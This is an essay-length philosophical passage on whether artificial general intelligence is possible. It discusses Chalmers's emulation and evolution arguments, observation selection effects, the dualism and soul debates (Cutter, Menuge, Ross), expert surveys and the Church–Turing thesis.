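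Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. He supports E1 by pointing out that every other organ of the body seems to be a machine. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. E3 then follows almost by definition if intelligence is a matter of behaviour. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulation might have no mind, but Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence entirely by what a system does or would do.

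The argument depends mostly on E2. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can simulate any machine made of them. Even if this is true, it concerns what is possible with unlimited time and memory, and it doesn't explain how anyone would read the necessary details from a living brain. He also argues that people are steadily getting better at understanding and simulating biological machinery, with no apparent limit. That progress is evidence about feasibility, but the claim that it has "no apparent limit" repeats argument A for one technology.

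J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose have each argued that human thought exceeds what computing machines can do. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but replies that his conclusion would hold even if they were right, because an AI doesn't have to be a computer. Penrose holds that the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits unusual quantum processes. If so, people might build an artefact that exploits the same processes. This reply is a good defence of AGI in general, but it doesn't help show that a digital computer could be an AGI, since the artefact it describes is closer to an assembled brain than to a program.

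Chalmers allows that human-level AI may be impossible if something nonphysical affects what the brain does and people can neither emulate nor create it. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

### Chalmers's argument from evolution

The other argument avoids any need to copy the brain:

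- V1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
- V2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
- V3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution has no foresight. Mutations occur at random, and those that help an animal reproduce tend to spread. Engineers can plan, test parts separately and borrow ideas that worked elsewhere. Chalmers infers that if a process without foresight produced intelligence, people should in principle be able to produce it much faster.

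Chalmers lists several ways to resist V1. Someone might hold that evolution had help from a superior intelligence or another nonmechanical process, that it needed an enormously complex history that nobody could repeat, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers added "mechanically and without miracles" (his own word is "nonmiraculously") to the premise to bring these doubts into the open. He still finds the premise plausible, though he claims only a prima facie case.

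Luck is the hardest of these doubts to dismiss, because it doesn't require anything supernatural. A shuffled pack of cards always ends up in some order, though the chance of any particular order is less than one in 10<sup>67</sup>. Someone trying to reproduce that order by shuffling would almost certainly fail. If intelligence arose by comparable luck, its existence would still show that it is physically possible, but would give little reason to think that a similar search would find it again.

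### Why existence does not show ease

The evolution of intelligence could be very improbable even though it happened on the one planet anybody has been able to study closely. As Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, nobody could have studied their own planet unless intelligence had evolved there. They call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions for making an observation restrict what the observer can see.

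Suppose that 10<sup>22</sup> planets have life. On the easy hypothesis, human-level intelligence evolves on one in a hundred of them, so it exists on 10<sup>20</sup> planets. On the hard hypothesis, it evolves on one in 10<sup>20</sup>, so it exists on about a hundred. On either hypothesis, every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. If the hard hypothesis is true, all of the hundred or so civilisations would be wrong to conclude from this that intelligence evolves easily.

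If there were only 10<sup>18</sup> living planets, the hard hypothesis would leave about a 1% chance that intelligence existed anywhere, so its existence would count heavily against that hypothesis. With 10<sup>22</sup>, both hypotheses make it practically certain that intelligence exists somewhere.

Whether one's own existence favours the easy hypothesis depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main candidates for this rule with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a separate numbered room, knowing all this. One of them then learns that their room is among the first ten, and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

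Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some relevant group. Before learning the room number, the person considers heads and tails equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Learning the number therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

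The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that people should take their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. On waking, the person considers tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the room number favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

The rules also disagree about the planets. Suppose someone starts out undecided between the easy and hard hypotheses. If the relevant group is all evolved intelligent beings, SSA leaves that person undecided, because everyone in the group finds that intelligence evolved on their planet under either hypothesis. SIA multiplies the odds of the easy hypothesis by 10<sup>20</sup> divided by 100, making it 10<sup>18</sup> times as likely as the hard one.

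Under SIA, the argument from evolution would therefore need almost no other support. But SIA has drawbacks. It would let us reach a nearly certain conclusion about biology without examining any biology. By the same reasoning, anyone who gave the slightest chance to an infinite universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom do not choose between the rules, so they ask what someone who rejects SIA could learn from the history of life.

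### Evidence from convergent evolution and timing

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence, and everything it requires, in their own ancestry, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the same abilities in other lineages. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding echolocation on Earth is ordinary evidence that it evolves easily. If someone initially thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like Earth, finding it here makes the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first.

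Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability, provides similar evidence about intelligence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Birds and mammals diverged about 320 million years ago, and the studies that Quanta Magazine describes are the best evidence so far that they evolved complex brain circuits independently. Human existence didn't require clever crows or octopuses, so their presence suggests that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal isn't extraordinarily difficult.

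The evidence is weaker for the steps before and after that. All these animals inherited nerve cells, which according to Shulman and Bostrom evolved only once and might have required extreme luck. They may also share less visible advantages. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. No living species but ours has taken the later step from clever animal to human-level intelligence. That step may be very difficult, or the first species to take it may drive out its rivals, as people may have done to the other hominids. Corvid intelligence might also be a dead end, like a chess program that beats every human player but can't be extended to anything else.

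The timing of human evolution offers another way around the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if evolution typically took about that long to produce intelligence, since the Sun's lifetime has nothing to do with biology. If evolution were typically much faster, people should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is typically much slower, and that Earth was lucky. In his model, intelligence requires a few "hard steps", each of which takes longer on average than a planet stays habitable.

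Robin Hanson compared this to picking a series of locks by trial and error within an hour, where we hear only about the people who succeed. Among those people, a lock that would take ten hours on average and one that would take a million years are both picked in a fraction of an hour. So we can't tell from these times how difficult the hardest locks are, but the time left at the end gives us some idea of how many hard locks there were.

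Watson (2025) writes in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that if there are *n* hard steps, the last should occur on average after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period. Carter assumed that Earth would be habitable for 10 billion years, so a single step would be expected after 5 billion years, close to the 4.5 billion that intelligence took to appear. More recent estimates put the habitable period at 5 or 6 billion years. With 6 billion, three steps give 4.5 billion. Watson also allows for long delays after some steps, such as the time oxygen took to build up in the air after photosynthesis began, and estimates that there were two or three hard steps.

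The evolution of intelligent life may not have required any highly improbable "hard steps". Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that people arrived late because Earth's surface became suitable for complex life only late. They don't claim to have refuted Carter's model, but their alternative explains the same timing without improbable steps. Even if there were only a few hard steps, intelligence could still be rare, because a single step can be arbitrarily improbable, as *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out.

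For AGI it also matters which steps were hard. Proposed hard steps include the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animal bodies and *Homo sapiens*. Engineers who can buy electricity and computer chips don't have to repeat the first four, so intelligence could be very rare in the universe and still be within their reach. A hard step in the evolution of the brain would be a stronger reason to doubt that AGI is feasible. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Carter's model implies with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. They conclude that, under SSA, intelligence could still have been extremely hard to evolve, but that the evidence rules out many particular ways it could have been hard, and so should still make human-level AI seem more feasible.

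### Builders who don't understand intelligence

Perhaps intelligence is physically possible and not very rare, but people aren't clever enough to build it. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that the human mind may be unable to grasp how the brain produces consciousness, just as a rat may be unable to grasp ideas that a monkey can. He believed that a natural explanation existed but that people lacked the kind of mind needed to find it. Someone could make the same argument about general intelligence, in which case AGI would be physically possible but infeasible, at least for people.

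The astronomer Simon Newcomb had the same thought before McGinn. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a September 1901 article in *McClure's Magazine*, he wondered whether a being who fully understood molecules and electric currents could ever explain them to us. He suggested it might be like our trying to explain a ship's engines to a fish. Within about thirty years, physicists had a good theory of molecules and electric currents. That doesn't refute McGinn, since some other question might really be closed to us, but it shows how hard it is to tell a permanent limit from a temporary one.

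A stronger reply is that people often make things work without understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered how it relieves pain. Evolution even produced intelligent brains without understanding anything, so not understanding intelligence can't by itself be an obstacle to building it.

Machine learning works in a similar way. Engineers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. They give it an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and measure how far its prediction is from the right answer. An algorithm then calculates how a small change to each number would affect the error, and changes each one slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can do things that nobody programmed into it and that its makers can only partly explain. OpenAI's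 engineers didn't know how to disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture when they trained the model that disproved it. Chalmers, writing before most of this progress, doubted that anyone would program an AI directly, and named machine learning and artificial evolution among the other possible routes.

This answers the claim that builders must understand what they build, but a search without understanding can still require too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to replay evolution. They estimated that the world's animals have around 10<sup>25</sup> nerve cells, and imagined simulating that many through a billion years of evolution in one year. This would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> calculations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated cells were. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>, and they calculated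 that another century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap.

Engineers could save much of this effort. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of its selection is for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom saw no good way to tell whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Machine learning saves a great deal by calculating which way to change each number in a model, whereas evolution has to try changes at random. The existence of brains doesn't show whether the savings are large enough to make AGI feasible, and the performance of trained systems is better evidence on that question.

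### Birds and powered flight

People who use argument B often compare the brain to a bird. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, wrote of flight in 1976 that "birds, bats and insects clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it." That is true, but the example of flying animals did not persuade an expert two years before the Wright brothers flew.

Newcomb accepted the example of birds. He wrote that a model bird would fly if it weighed no more than a real bird and moved its wings the same way. But he doubted that a machine could carry a person, because doubling a flying machine's length, width and height makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He saw the same limit in nature, where the largest flying animal was the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a large meal. He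 concluded that a machine able to carry a man "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force", and that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

On 17 December 1903 the Wrights flew a petrol-engined machine made of wood, cloth and wire. Newcomb's arithmetic was right, but it didn't rule out heavier machines flying, because a wing's lift also grows with the square of its speed. A machine twice the size can support itself by flying about 41% faster. It then needs more power for its weight, and petrol engines were just becoming light enough to provide it.

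Birds had proved that something heavier than air could fly under its own power, but not that anything as heavy as a person could, or that people could make a good enough engine. Newcomb didn't know that an animal that heavy had already flown. *Quetzalcoatlus*, a flying reptile that palaeontologists named in 1975, probably weighed more than a man.

In this respect the brain is a better precedent than the condor. The brain already has human-level intelligence, so an argument from scale like Newcomb's doesn't apply to a machine meant to match it, though it could still apply to machines far more intelligent than people. Newcomb's doubts about engines have a counterpart, since people might lack the computing power or the training methods for AGI. As with engines, only progress in those technologies could remove that doubt.

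### Cells and molecular machines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "molecular assemblers", tiny devices that would build things by holding reactive molecules in the right positions. They might make almost any material with atomic precision, as well as more assemblers. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought such devices were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters in which they argued about it.

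Smalley had objected that an assembler would need many minute fingers to control the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, had no such fingers and didn't need them. Enzymes speed up particular reactions in living cells, and ribosomes build the cells' proteins. Cells are full of molecular machines that make other molecular machines, even though heat constantly jostles them.

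Smalley accepted the example immediately. If the assembler used something like enzymes, he wrote, it could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't build anything that water would destroy. Living things don't make steel or silicon crystals. He asked what would replace water in Drexler's design.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together. Chemical groups placed next to the reacting molecules could do some of what a liquid does in ordinary chemistry. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that getting the right one would require something very much like an enzyme, in a liquid.

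Smalley overstated the need for water, since the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. In a 2004 letter, Drexler wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusion but none would endorse the claim that water is essential. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reproduces the letter in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004). The overstatement weakens Smalley's argument, but it doesn't show that Drexler's factories would work, and nobody has built one.

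The existence of cells proved that molecular machines can build complicated things, including copies of themselves, but not that very different machines could do so in dry conditions and with other materials. Both men accepted this existence proof but disagreed about how much of the cell a designer could leave out.

The Wrights faced the same question about birds and could answer it by testing some two hundred small wings in a wind tunnel to learn which shapes produced lift. They kept the curved wing and left out feathers and flapping. A designer who wants a machine that thinks but isn't a brain also has to leave things out, perhaps including living cells and their chemistry, but there is no agreed theory of which features of the brain make it intelligent. A digital computer could replace the brain if the brain's pattern of computation is enough, but if general intelligence depends on something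 that only living tissue does, the brain is a precedent for little beyond assembled or grown brains.

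## Whether denying that AGI is possible requires belief in a soul

Many people who use argument B add the rider B6, that anyone who denies its conclusion must believe in something immaterial, such as a soul. In its clearest form, this charge offers a choice of three views:

- The mind does nothing that a Turing machine couldn't do, so people can replicate it.
- The mind does something that no Turing machine can do, but it obeys physical laws, so people can replicate it with another kind of machine.
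- The mind does something that no Turing machine can do, and nobody can replicate it, so dualism is true.

Hypercomputation is any process that produces results no Turing machine can compute. Some people charge that denying the possibility of AGI requires belief in a soul. They argue that anyone who rejects dualism must hold that the mind is either computable or a physical hypercomputer, and that AGI is possible in both cases.

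### Are there only three options?

The list divides views of the mind by whether a Turing machine could do what the mind does and, if not, whether the mind still obeys physical laws. Every view of the mind implies an answer to these questions, so the list covers all the possibilities. The problem lies in the conclusions drawn from each answer.

If the mind is computable, some program could do what it does, but people might never find that program. Similarly, a machine could enter a vault's thousand-digit combination in minutes, but a thief who doesn't know the combination could guess until the end of the universe without finding it. Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the related claim that producing human-like intelligence by machine learning is intractable. They may be wrong, but someone can accept their claim without believing in a soul.

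If the mind is a physical hypercomputer, as Penrose believes, no digital computer could replicate everything it does. Another kind of machine might, but only if people could discover how the brain does it and build a device that does the same.

The last option combines dualism with the claim that the mind can't be replicated, although neither implies the other. The mind could be physical but too complicated for anyone to copy, or it could be immaterial even though what it does is computable.

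The strength of the charge therefore depends on what the sceptic denies. It is strong against someone who accepts that brains are material and intelligent but says that no artefact of any kind could be intelligent. In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, the philosopher Brian Cutter imagines scientists who assemble a human embryo molecule by molecule and let it grow into an adult. A physicalist would expect this adult to behave as intelligently as anyone else with the same body and upbringing. To deny this, the sceptic would need a law of nature that makes the same arrangement of matter behave differently depending on who put it together, and nobody has any evidence of such a law.

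Even belief in a soul may not be enough to defend this sceptic's position. Cutter, who considers what we should expect of machines if people have souls, thinks the assembled embryo would very plausibly receive a soul too. The sceptic could refuse to call the resulting adult an artefact, but that is only a decision about how to use the word.

Someone can hold that digital computers can't be generally intelligent, or that people will never manage to build an AGI, without believing in a soul, because each claim is consistent with physicalism.

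### Physicalists and dualists on both sides

The inventor Ray Kurzweil rejects the soul and accepts that AGI is possible. The philosopher Angus Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, places him among those who think a suitably programmed computer could have all the powers of the human mind. Kurzweil expects machines to match or exceed human intelligence in every area this century.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is impossible, but they describe their position as a version of strict materialism. They claim that people can't obtain the right equations and measurements for a system as complex as a brain. They don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if people had them.

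Landgrebe and Smith's view doesn't commit them to a soul, even unknowingly. Someone can believe that the weather is entirely physical and still say that nobody will ever forecast whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon ten years from now. Landgrebe and Smith may be wrong about what people can model, but their view is consistent, and that is enough to refute B6. John Searle, who argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding, also rejected dualism.

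David Chalmers argues from emulation and evolution that people will probably create AI. He is also a property dualist, so he thinks that consciousness is not physical, but he doesn't believe in a separate soul. He thinks laws of nature connect conscious experience to the way a system is organised. Under his principle of organisational invariance, two systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A silicon copy of a brain that preserved the right pattern would therefore be conscious as well as intelligent.

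Menuge, a dualist who believes in an immaterial soul, doubts that machines could ever match people. He argues that five of the soul's powers are probably beyond any purely physical system that learns, including a brain. He rejects premise B2 because he thinks that a person is generally intelligent but a brain alone is not.

| | Accepts that AGI is possible | Denies or doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist | Kurzweil | Landgrebe and Smith (for computers) |
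| Dualist | Chalmers | Menuge |

Descartes belongs with Menuge, and he made an unusually testable prediction. In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, he argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. He thought a machine would need a separate mechanism for each situation, while human reason works in all of them. Chatbots now answer almost anything people say to them, which removes Descartes's main example of what a machine couldn't do, but a dualist doesn't have to accept his prediction.

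### Could a machine have a soul?

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the objection that thinking requires an immortal soul, which God has given to every person but not to animals or machines. Turing accepted no part of this, but he answered it on its own terms. He argued that it put a serious limit on God's power, since an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant. God would presumably do so only if the elephant had a brain good enough for the soul to use, and the same could apply to a machine. Turing wrote that people who built such a machine would no more be usurping God's power than parents do when they have children, since both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

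This reply shows that someone can believe thought requires a soul without concluding that machines can't think, though it doesn't show that God would ever give a machine a soul. To rule out thinking machines, a theist needs a further reason to believe that God would refuse.

Cutter has looked for a reason to think that people could have souls but an AI could not, and has not found a convincing one. He imagines intelligent aliens made of green goo, with languages, governments and art. If people have souls, he argues, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that these aliens have them too. It is then hard to find a difference that would justify dismissing the idea for an AI that behaves like a person and is organised in a similar way. The material can't be the difference, because the aliens aren't made of what we are either. Being alive might be, but any definition of life broad enough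 to include the aliens may also include some future machines.

Cutter also suggests that a soul may join any physical system that is fit to have one. A rock is unfit because it would give a soul almost nothing to do. A fit system might need senses, a wide range of behaviour and a way to hold information in mind while reasoning, and a machine could have all of these. He concludes that if people have souls and eventually build AGI, the probability that some AGIs will have souls is more than about 0.25. He defines AGI purely by behaviour and organisation, so a machine without a soul could count as AGI too.

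Other believers think that machines will never have souls. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, from May 2026, says that no computer system can create a conscience that tells good from evil. As *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* (2026) points out, Catholics don't have to agree with everything in an encyclical, and Cutter is Catholic. The encyclical accepts that AI may imitate language, behaviour and analytical skills, and mainly denies that AI has feelings, understanding and moral responsibility. Someone could accept most of this and still expect machines to do any intellectual task that people can do.

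*Big Bots Don't Cry*, a post by a computer scientist, combines these views in a similar way. The writer believes in a soul but considers memory, reasoning and learning largely computational, and can imagine a computer doing the equivalent of a baby's crying but not feeling a baby's need to be held. If this is right, a machine might lack everything that makes a baby's crying matter and still pass an exam in medicine.

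Holloway, who complained about the "algorithm of the gaps", has tried to turn the charge of believing in an immaterial mind against physicalists. In Mind Matters' *How the Physicalist Theory of Mind Blows Itself Up*, he argues that if the mind is a program, and programs are immaterial, then the mind is immaterial. But "program" can mean either an abstract set of instructions or a physical process that follows them. A cake is made of flour and eggs, though its recipe is abstract. Physicalists who compare the mind to software usually mean the physical process.

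### Ross's argument that thought is not physical

A better argument for dualism comes from the philosopher James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. Its basic form is:

- R1. Formal thinking, such as adding or reasoning logically, is determinate.
- R2. No physical process is determinate.
- R3. Therefore formal thinking is not a physical process.

Here, a thought is "determinate" if there is a fact about exactly which operation it carries out. The term has nothing to do with whether the future is fixed.

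For R2, Ross adapted an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke defined an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 68 quus 57 is 5. If a calculator has only ever received numbers below 57, everything it has displayed fits "quus" as well as "plus".

Testing the calculator with larger numbers would rule out this version of quus, but other versions would remain. Ross described a rule that gives the ordinary sum for the next 10<sup>40</sup> years and one more than the sum after that. No calculator will last long enough to show whether it follows this rule or addition. He concluded that no physical fact about a calculator determines that it is adding rather than following some rival rule, and that it therefore only simulates addition.

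People are different, according to R1. Someone who knows that the streets are wet whenever it rains, and that it is raining, can infer that the streets are wet. Logicians call this pattern *modus ponens*, and it is valid because it cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the subject. Ross argued that if there were no fact about whether the person was using this pattern or a similar one that sometimes fails, there would be no fact about whether the reasoning was valid.

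A physicalist could answer that people only simulate addition too. Ross thought this was self-defeating, because to deny that anyone really adds, the physicalist has to know exactly what adding would be, and knowing that already requires the kind of definite thinking the physicalist denies.

### Physicalist replies to Ross

Some philosophers reject R1. Edward Feser (2013), who defends Ross, names Daniel Dennett and Bernard Williams as examples in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. They can say that a word like "plus" has a clear enough meaning if people use it in the same way and correct one another's mistakes, even if nothing in any one person's head settles every possible sum.

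Peter Dillard defends a version of this reply in which people count as understanding one another if what they say doesn't provoke blank stares or puzzled looks. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, objects that such reactions are a poor guide to logic. Students often find the argument "either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; so the sky is blue" bizarre, though it is valid. Many accept "if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining", which is invalid. Feser is right that people's reactions don't determine whether an argument is valid, but a physicalist can accept this and still use a community's practice to explain what its words mean.

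Other physicalists reject R2. They can point out that a calculator has inner workings as well as a list of past answers. The way its circuits carry digits determines what it would display for numbers that nobody has entered. Feser answers with another point from Kripke, that real machines wear out and break, so what a machine would display isn't always the right answer. To call a wrong answer a malfunction, we have to know which operation the machine is supposed to carry out, which was the original question.

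Many physicalists explain malfunctions by history. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping. Perhaps evolution and learning give brain processes functions in the same way. This could explain why an ordinary arithmetic mistake is a mistake, but it is less clear how natural selection could favour addition over a rule that differs from it only after 10<sup>40</sup> years.

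Dillard made a different objection to R2 in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011). He argued that Ross shows at most that we can't tell from the physical evidence which operation someone is carrying out, and that there may still be a physical fact about which one it is. In a later paper, Dillard compared cell division (mitosis) with an imaginary process called "schmitosis", which is identical for a large number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. The divisions observed so far fit both, yet nobody concludes that cells divide by immaterial means. Feser replies that the comparison fails because cell division, unlike a thought, doesn't mean anything.

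Ross's supporters also have to explain how being immaterial would make thoughts determinate. Kripke's puzzle applies to what goes through a person's mind as well as to calculators. If someone thinks the words "I mean plus", we can ask what "plus" means in that thought. Feser answers that words and images in the mind belong to the imagination, which he takes to be bodily, and that the intellect grasps concepts directly. But this mostly repeats the claim that the intellect has determinate thoughts, without explaining how. Explaining how thoughts get their exact meaning is a problem for physicalists, but dualists haven't solved it either.

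Even if Ross's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that AGI is impossible. He accepted that machines produce the same sums as people, perhaps more reliably. His argument depends on the claim that no list of answers, however long, could distinguish real addition from a simulation, so it gives no reason to expect a machine to get a sum wrong, fail to find a proof or give worse advice than a person. Someone persuaded by Ross could say that an AGI wouldn't really think, but it would still be an AGI if intelligence is judged by performance.

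### Powers that a machine might lack

Menuge goes further than Ross, because some of the five powers he lists would affect what people can do. The five are insight into why something is true, awareness of where one's own instructions are leading, free will, knowledge of necessary truths, and a kind of creativity that doesn't just recombine existing ideas.

Menuge accepts that a language model can find *modus ponens* in its training data and use it correctly, but he compares the model to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. With different training data, the same method would have produced a fallacy, and retraining could make the model abandon the correct rule. A student who has followed a proof of the rule knows why it holds in every possible case. This may be a real difference in understanding, but he concedes that it need not show in the output.

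Menuge's example of awareness comes from the index of a colleague's book. The entry for "infinite loop" said "see vicious circle", and the entry for "vicious circle" said "see infinite loop". A reader soon notices the joke and stops, but a simple program following the same instructions would continue until something outside it stopped it. Programmers can add a second program that detects and stops many such loops. Menuge replies, following J. R. Lucas, that the two programs together are a different machine from the original.

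The new machine gets out of the loop, and for AGI it doesn't matter whether that ability belongs to one simple thing or to several parts working together. Turing proved that no program can detect every infinite loop, but Menuge accepts that people can't either.

Menuge's evidence for free will includes a treatment for obsessive–compulsive disorder. The psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz taught patients to shift their attention to something else when they felt an urge to check a lock again, and after ten weeks he found changes in their brains. Menuge takes this as a sign that an immaterial will can alter the brain. But if deciding and paying attention are brain processes, we would also expect practice to change the brain, as it does when someone learns the violin. The result is about equally likely on either view, so it hardly favours one over the other.

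The claim about creativity is the easiest to test. Menuge argues that a machine can recombine what it has learned, but can't make a leap like Einstein's when he described gravity as the curvature of space and time. He cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained a language model on its own output. By the ninth generation, a passage about English architecture had degenerated into repetitive text about jackrabbits.

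That experiment shows what can happen when a system learns from its own mistakes without a check on them. With a reliable check, the outcome can be very different. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given the rules of chess but no human games, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is even harder to dismiss as a rearrangement of human work, since mathematicians had looked for an answer for years. Menuge could reply that both systems explored a space people had already defined, while Einstein changed the space. But Menuge's limit would then apply to far fewer achievements, of a kind most people never manage.

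Dualism would make AGI impossible only if souls changed what people say and do in ways that no physical system without a soul could match, and if artefacts had no souls. Chalmers's dualism doesn't meet the first condition, and Cutter sees no good reason to be confident that the second holds. Menuge's dualism might meet both, but his examples don't show that it does.

### What philosophers and other experts believe

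In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 philosophers. About 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32% towards non-physicalism. Dualism and its relatives are therefore respectable enough that calling someone a dualist doesn't refute them. The figures also don't show how many philosophers think AGI is possible, since some non-physicalists, including Chalmers, think it is.

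*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds, conducted in February and March 2025. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked how likely it was that such minds are possible in principle. Among the 66 who answered, the median was 90%, the mean was 86.4% and the most common answer was 100%. The median probability that anyone would ever create one was 73%.

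These answers are about consciousness, so they don't directly measure belief in AGI. Most participants thought AGI would probably come first. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

The survey is good evidence that many people who have studied the subject take the possibility of conscious computers seriously. It would be stronger evidence that they are right if the participants had reached their views from independent evidence. Some of them cited the lack of evidence for a barrier, or for biology being required, which is argument A applied to consciousness. If many experts rely on the same failure to find an obstacle, their number doesn't make that failure stronger evidence.

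## Whether a computer could reproduce what a brain does

Argument B supports the claim that some artefact could be generally intelligent. That artefact could be a digital computer only if a computer could reproduce what a brain does, or at least the part of it that makes the brain intelligent. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did not settle whether a computer could do this in their work of the 1930s, though some philosophers have written as though they did. David Deutsch has a better argument, based on physics.

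### What Church and Turing claimed

In 1936 a "computer" was a person whose job was to do long calculations by following fixed rules, and Turing designed his machine as an idealised model of such a person. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can do any calculation that such a person could do by rote.

The philosopher Jack Copeland explains which methods this covers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023). The instructions must be exact and finite in number, and following them correctly must give the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able, in principle, to follow them with only pencil and paper and without any insight or ingenuity. Long division qualifies, but writing a good wedding speech doesn't, at least in the way people normally do it.

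Church, Turing, Emil Post and others defined this kind of calculation in very different ways, but all their definitions cover exactly the same functions. This agreement is good evidence for the thesis. The AI pioneer Allen Newell took it as evidence that no machine of any kind could do more than a Turing machine. Copeland calls this the "equivalence fallacy", because the definitions were all attempts to describe what a person can do by rote. Their agreement doesn't tell us whether some machine could do more.

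An accelerating Turing machine is an imaginary machine that can do more than an ordinary Turing machine. It takes one minute for its first step, half a minute for its second, a quarter of a minute for its third and so on, so it finishes infinitely many steps within two minutes. It could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. The machine writes 0 on its tape, runs the program, and changes the 0 to a 1 only if the program stops. After two minutes the tape shows the right answer. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it may well be physically impossible, but the Church–Turing thesis doesn't rule it out. Whether any real object can compute something a Turing machine can't depends on the laws of physics.

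### Deutsch's argument from physics

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed replacing the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns what a person can calculate with pencil and paper, with a physical principle that "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by a universal computer operating by finite means. Deutsch calls a simulation perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps, each step involves only a finite part of the machine, and the rule for the steps can be written down in full.

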